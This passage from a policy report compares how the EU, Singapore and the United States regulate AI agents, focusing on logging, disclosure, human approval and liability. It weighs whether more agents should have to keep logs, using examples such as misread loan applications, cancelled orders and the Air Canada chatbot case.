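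Such an arrangement catches some faults better than others. A reviewer who sees only borderline cases would miss the applicant with the misread income, because an income of €3,000 a year leads to a clear refusal. Reviewing random samples could catch the error if it happened often. The applicant could also complain, and is more likely to because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them. Six months of logs may not be enough if the applicant learns of a pattern of unfair refusals a year later. Banks must keep these logs with their other records under financial law, which may require keeping them for more than six months.

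Switching off the agent would leave earlier refusals in place. To reopen them, the lender would need the detailed log to find every application in which the second agent had misread the income.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's IMDA wrote its 2026 framework specifically for agents. It is voluntary, but it applies to ordinary commercial agents as well as those in sensitive fields. For the shop's refunds, the EU's Act requires only disclosure and marking, while IMDA's advice covers payment limits, human approval and logs of tool calls. IMDA also recommends checking whether reviewers are paying attention, which addresses the two-second approval more directly than the Act's general wording.

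The shop faces no penalty for ignoring Singapore's advice. The EU, by contrast, can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the duties described here, with lower limits for small companies. A large customer could make Singapore's advice binding by writing it into a contract, but an individual shopper lacks the bargaining power to do so.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It supports voluntary, industry-led standards for secure agents that can work together. NIST has also proposed work on identifying agents, controlling their access and keeping an audit trail of their actions. These measures could help in cases like the 40 orders cancelled through an employee's login. NIST's standards don't require companies to keep logs unless a law or contract adopts them.

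US courts are deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court held that the user who directs a shopping agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the main US computer crime law, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The ruling concerned a preliminary order, so it doesn't settle the case.

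### Whether more agents should have to keep logs

The best argument for wider duties is that companies currently decide whether to keep evidence against themselves. Under the AI Act, a shop could tell customers that its agent is an AI and then delete every conversation the same day, unless another law required it to keep them. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada with the help of a screenshot, but a customer who had relied on a false promise and had not saved a copy would have nothing to show a court. Storage is cheap, so its cost is a weak excuse for keeping no records of short runs.

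Connecting each tool to a logging system costs more than storing the logs, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. The EU has just moved to reduce the burden on smaller businesses with the Omnibus, which simplifies their paperwork among other changes. Logging rules would also do little to stop people who set out to deceive. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) argues that the disclosure duty mainly binds those who already intend to comply. The same limit applies to logging, since a fraudster who won't label a fake is also unlikely to keep honest logs.

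Privacy is a stronger objection. A duty to store every conversation for six months would make companies hold many addresses, complaints and health details, mostly about customers whose problems the agent had solved. Data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. The risk is hard to justify if nobody reads the logs, and Article 12 only requires that the system can produce them. With forty complaints a day, the invented shop would collect about 7,300 conversations in six months. It could afford to have someone read one in twenty, which at five minutes each would take 30 hours and cost about £550, but a duty to store the records wouldn't require it to.

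On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a different kind of rule for agents that buy things for consumers, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. According to William Fry, consumers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only certain ones (such as those above a set price), or none. If the agent's provider was paid to suggest a purchase, the agent would have to say so and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. The rule depends on consumers reading what they confirm, and it wouldn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't help Robinhood's customers.

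A narrow logging duty would avoid much of the privacy problem. The law could require companies to record only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and contracts, along with the amount, the time, the policy in force and the name of anyone who approved them. The shop would then have a record of the £80 refund but not of a wrong answer about the return period. To cover wrong answers, the law could require the shop to send customers a copy of the chat, so that they would not have to save the evidence themselves, as Moffatt did.
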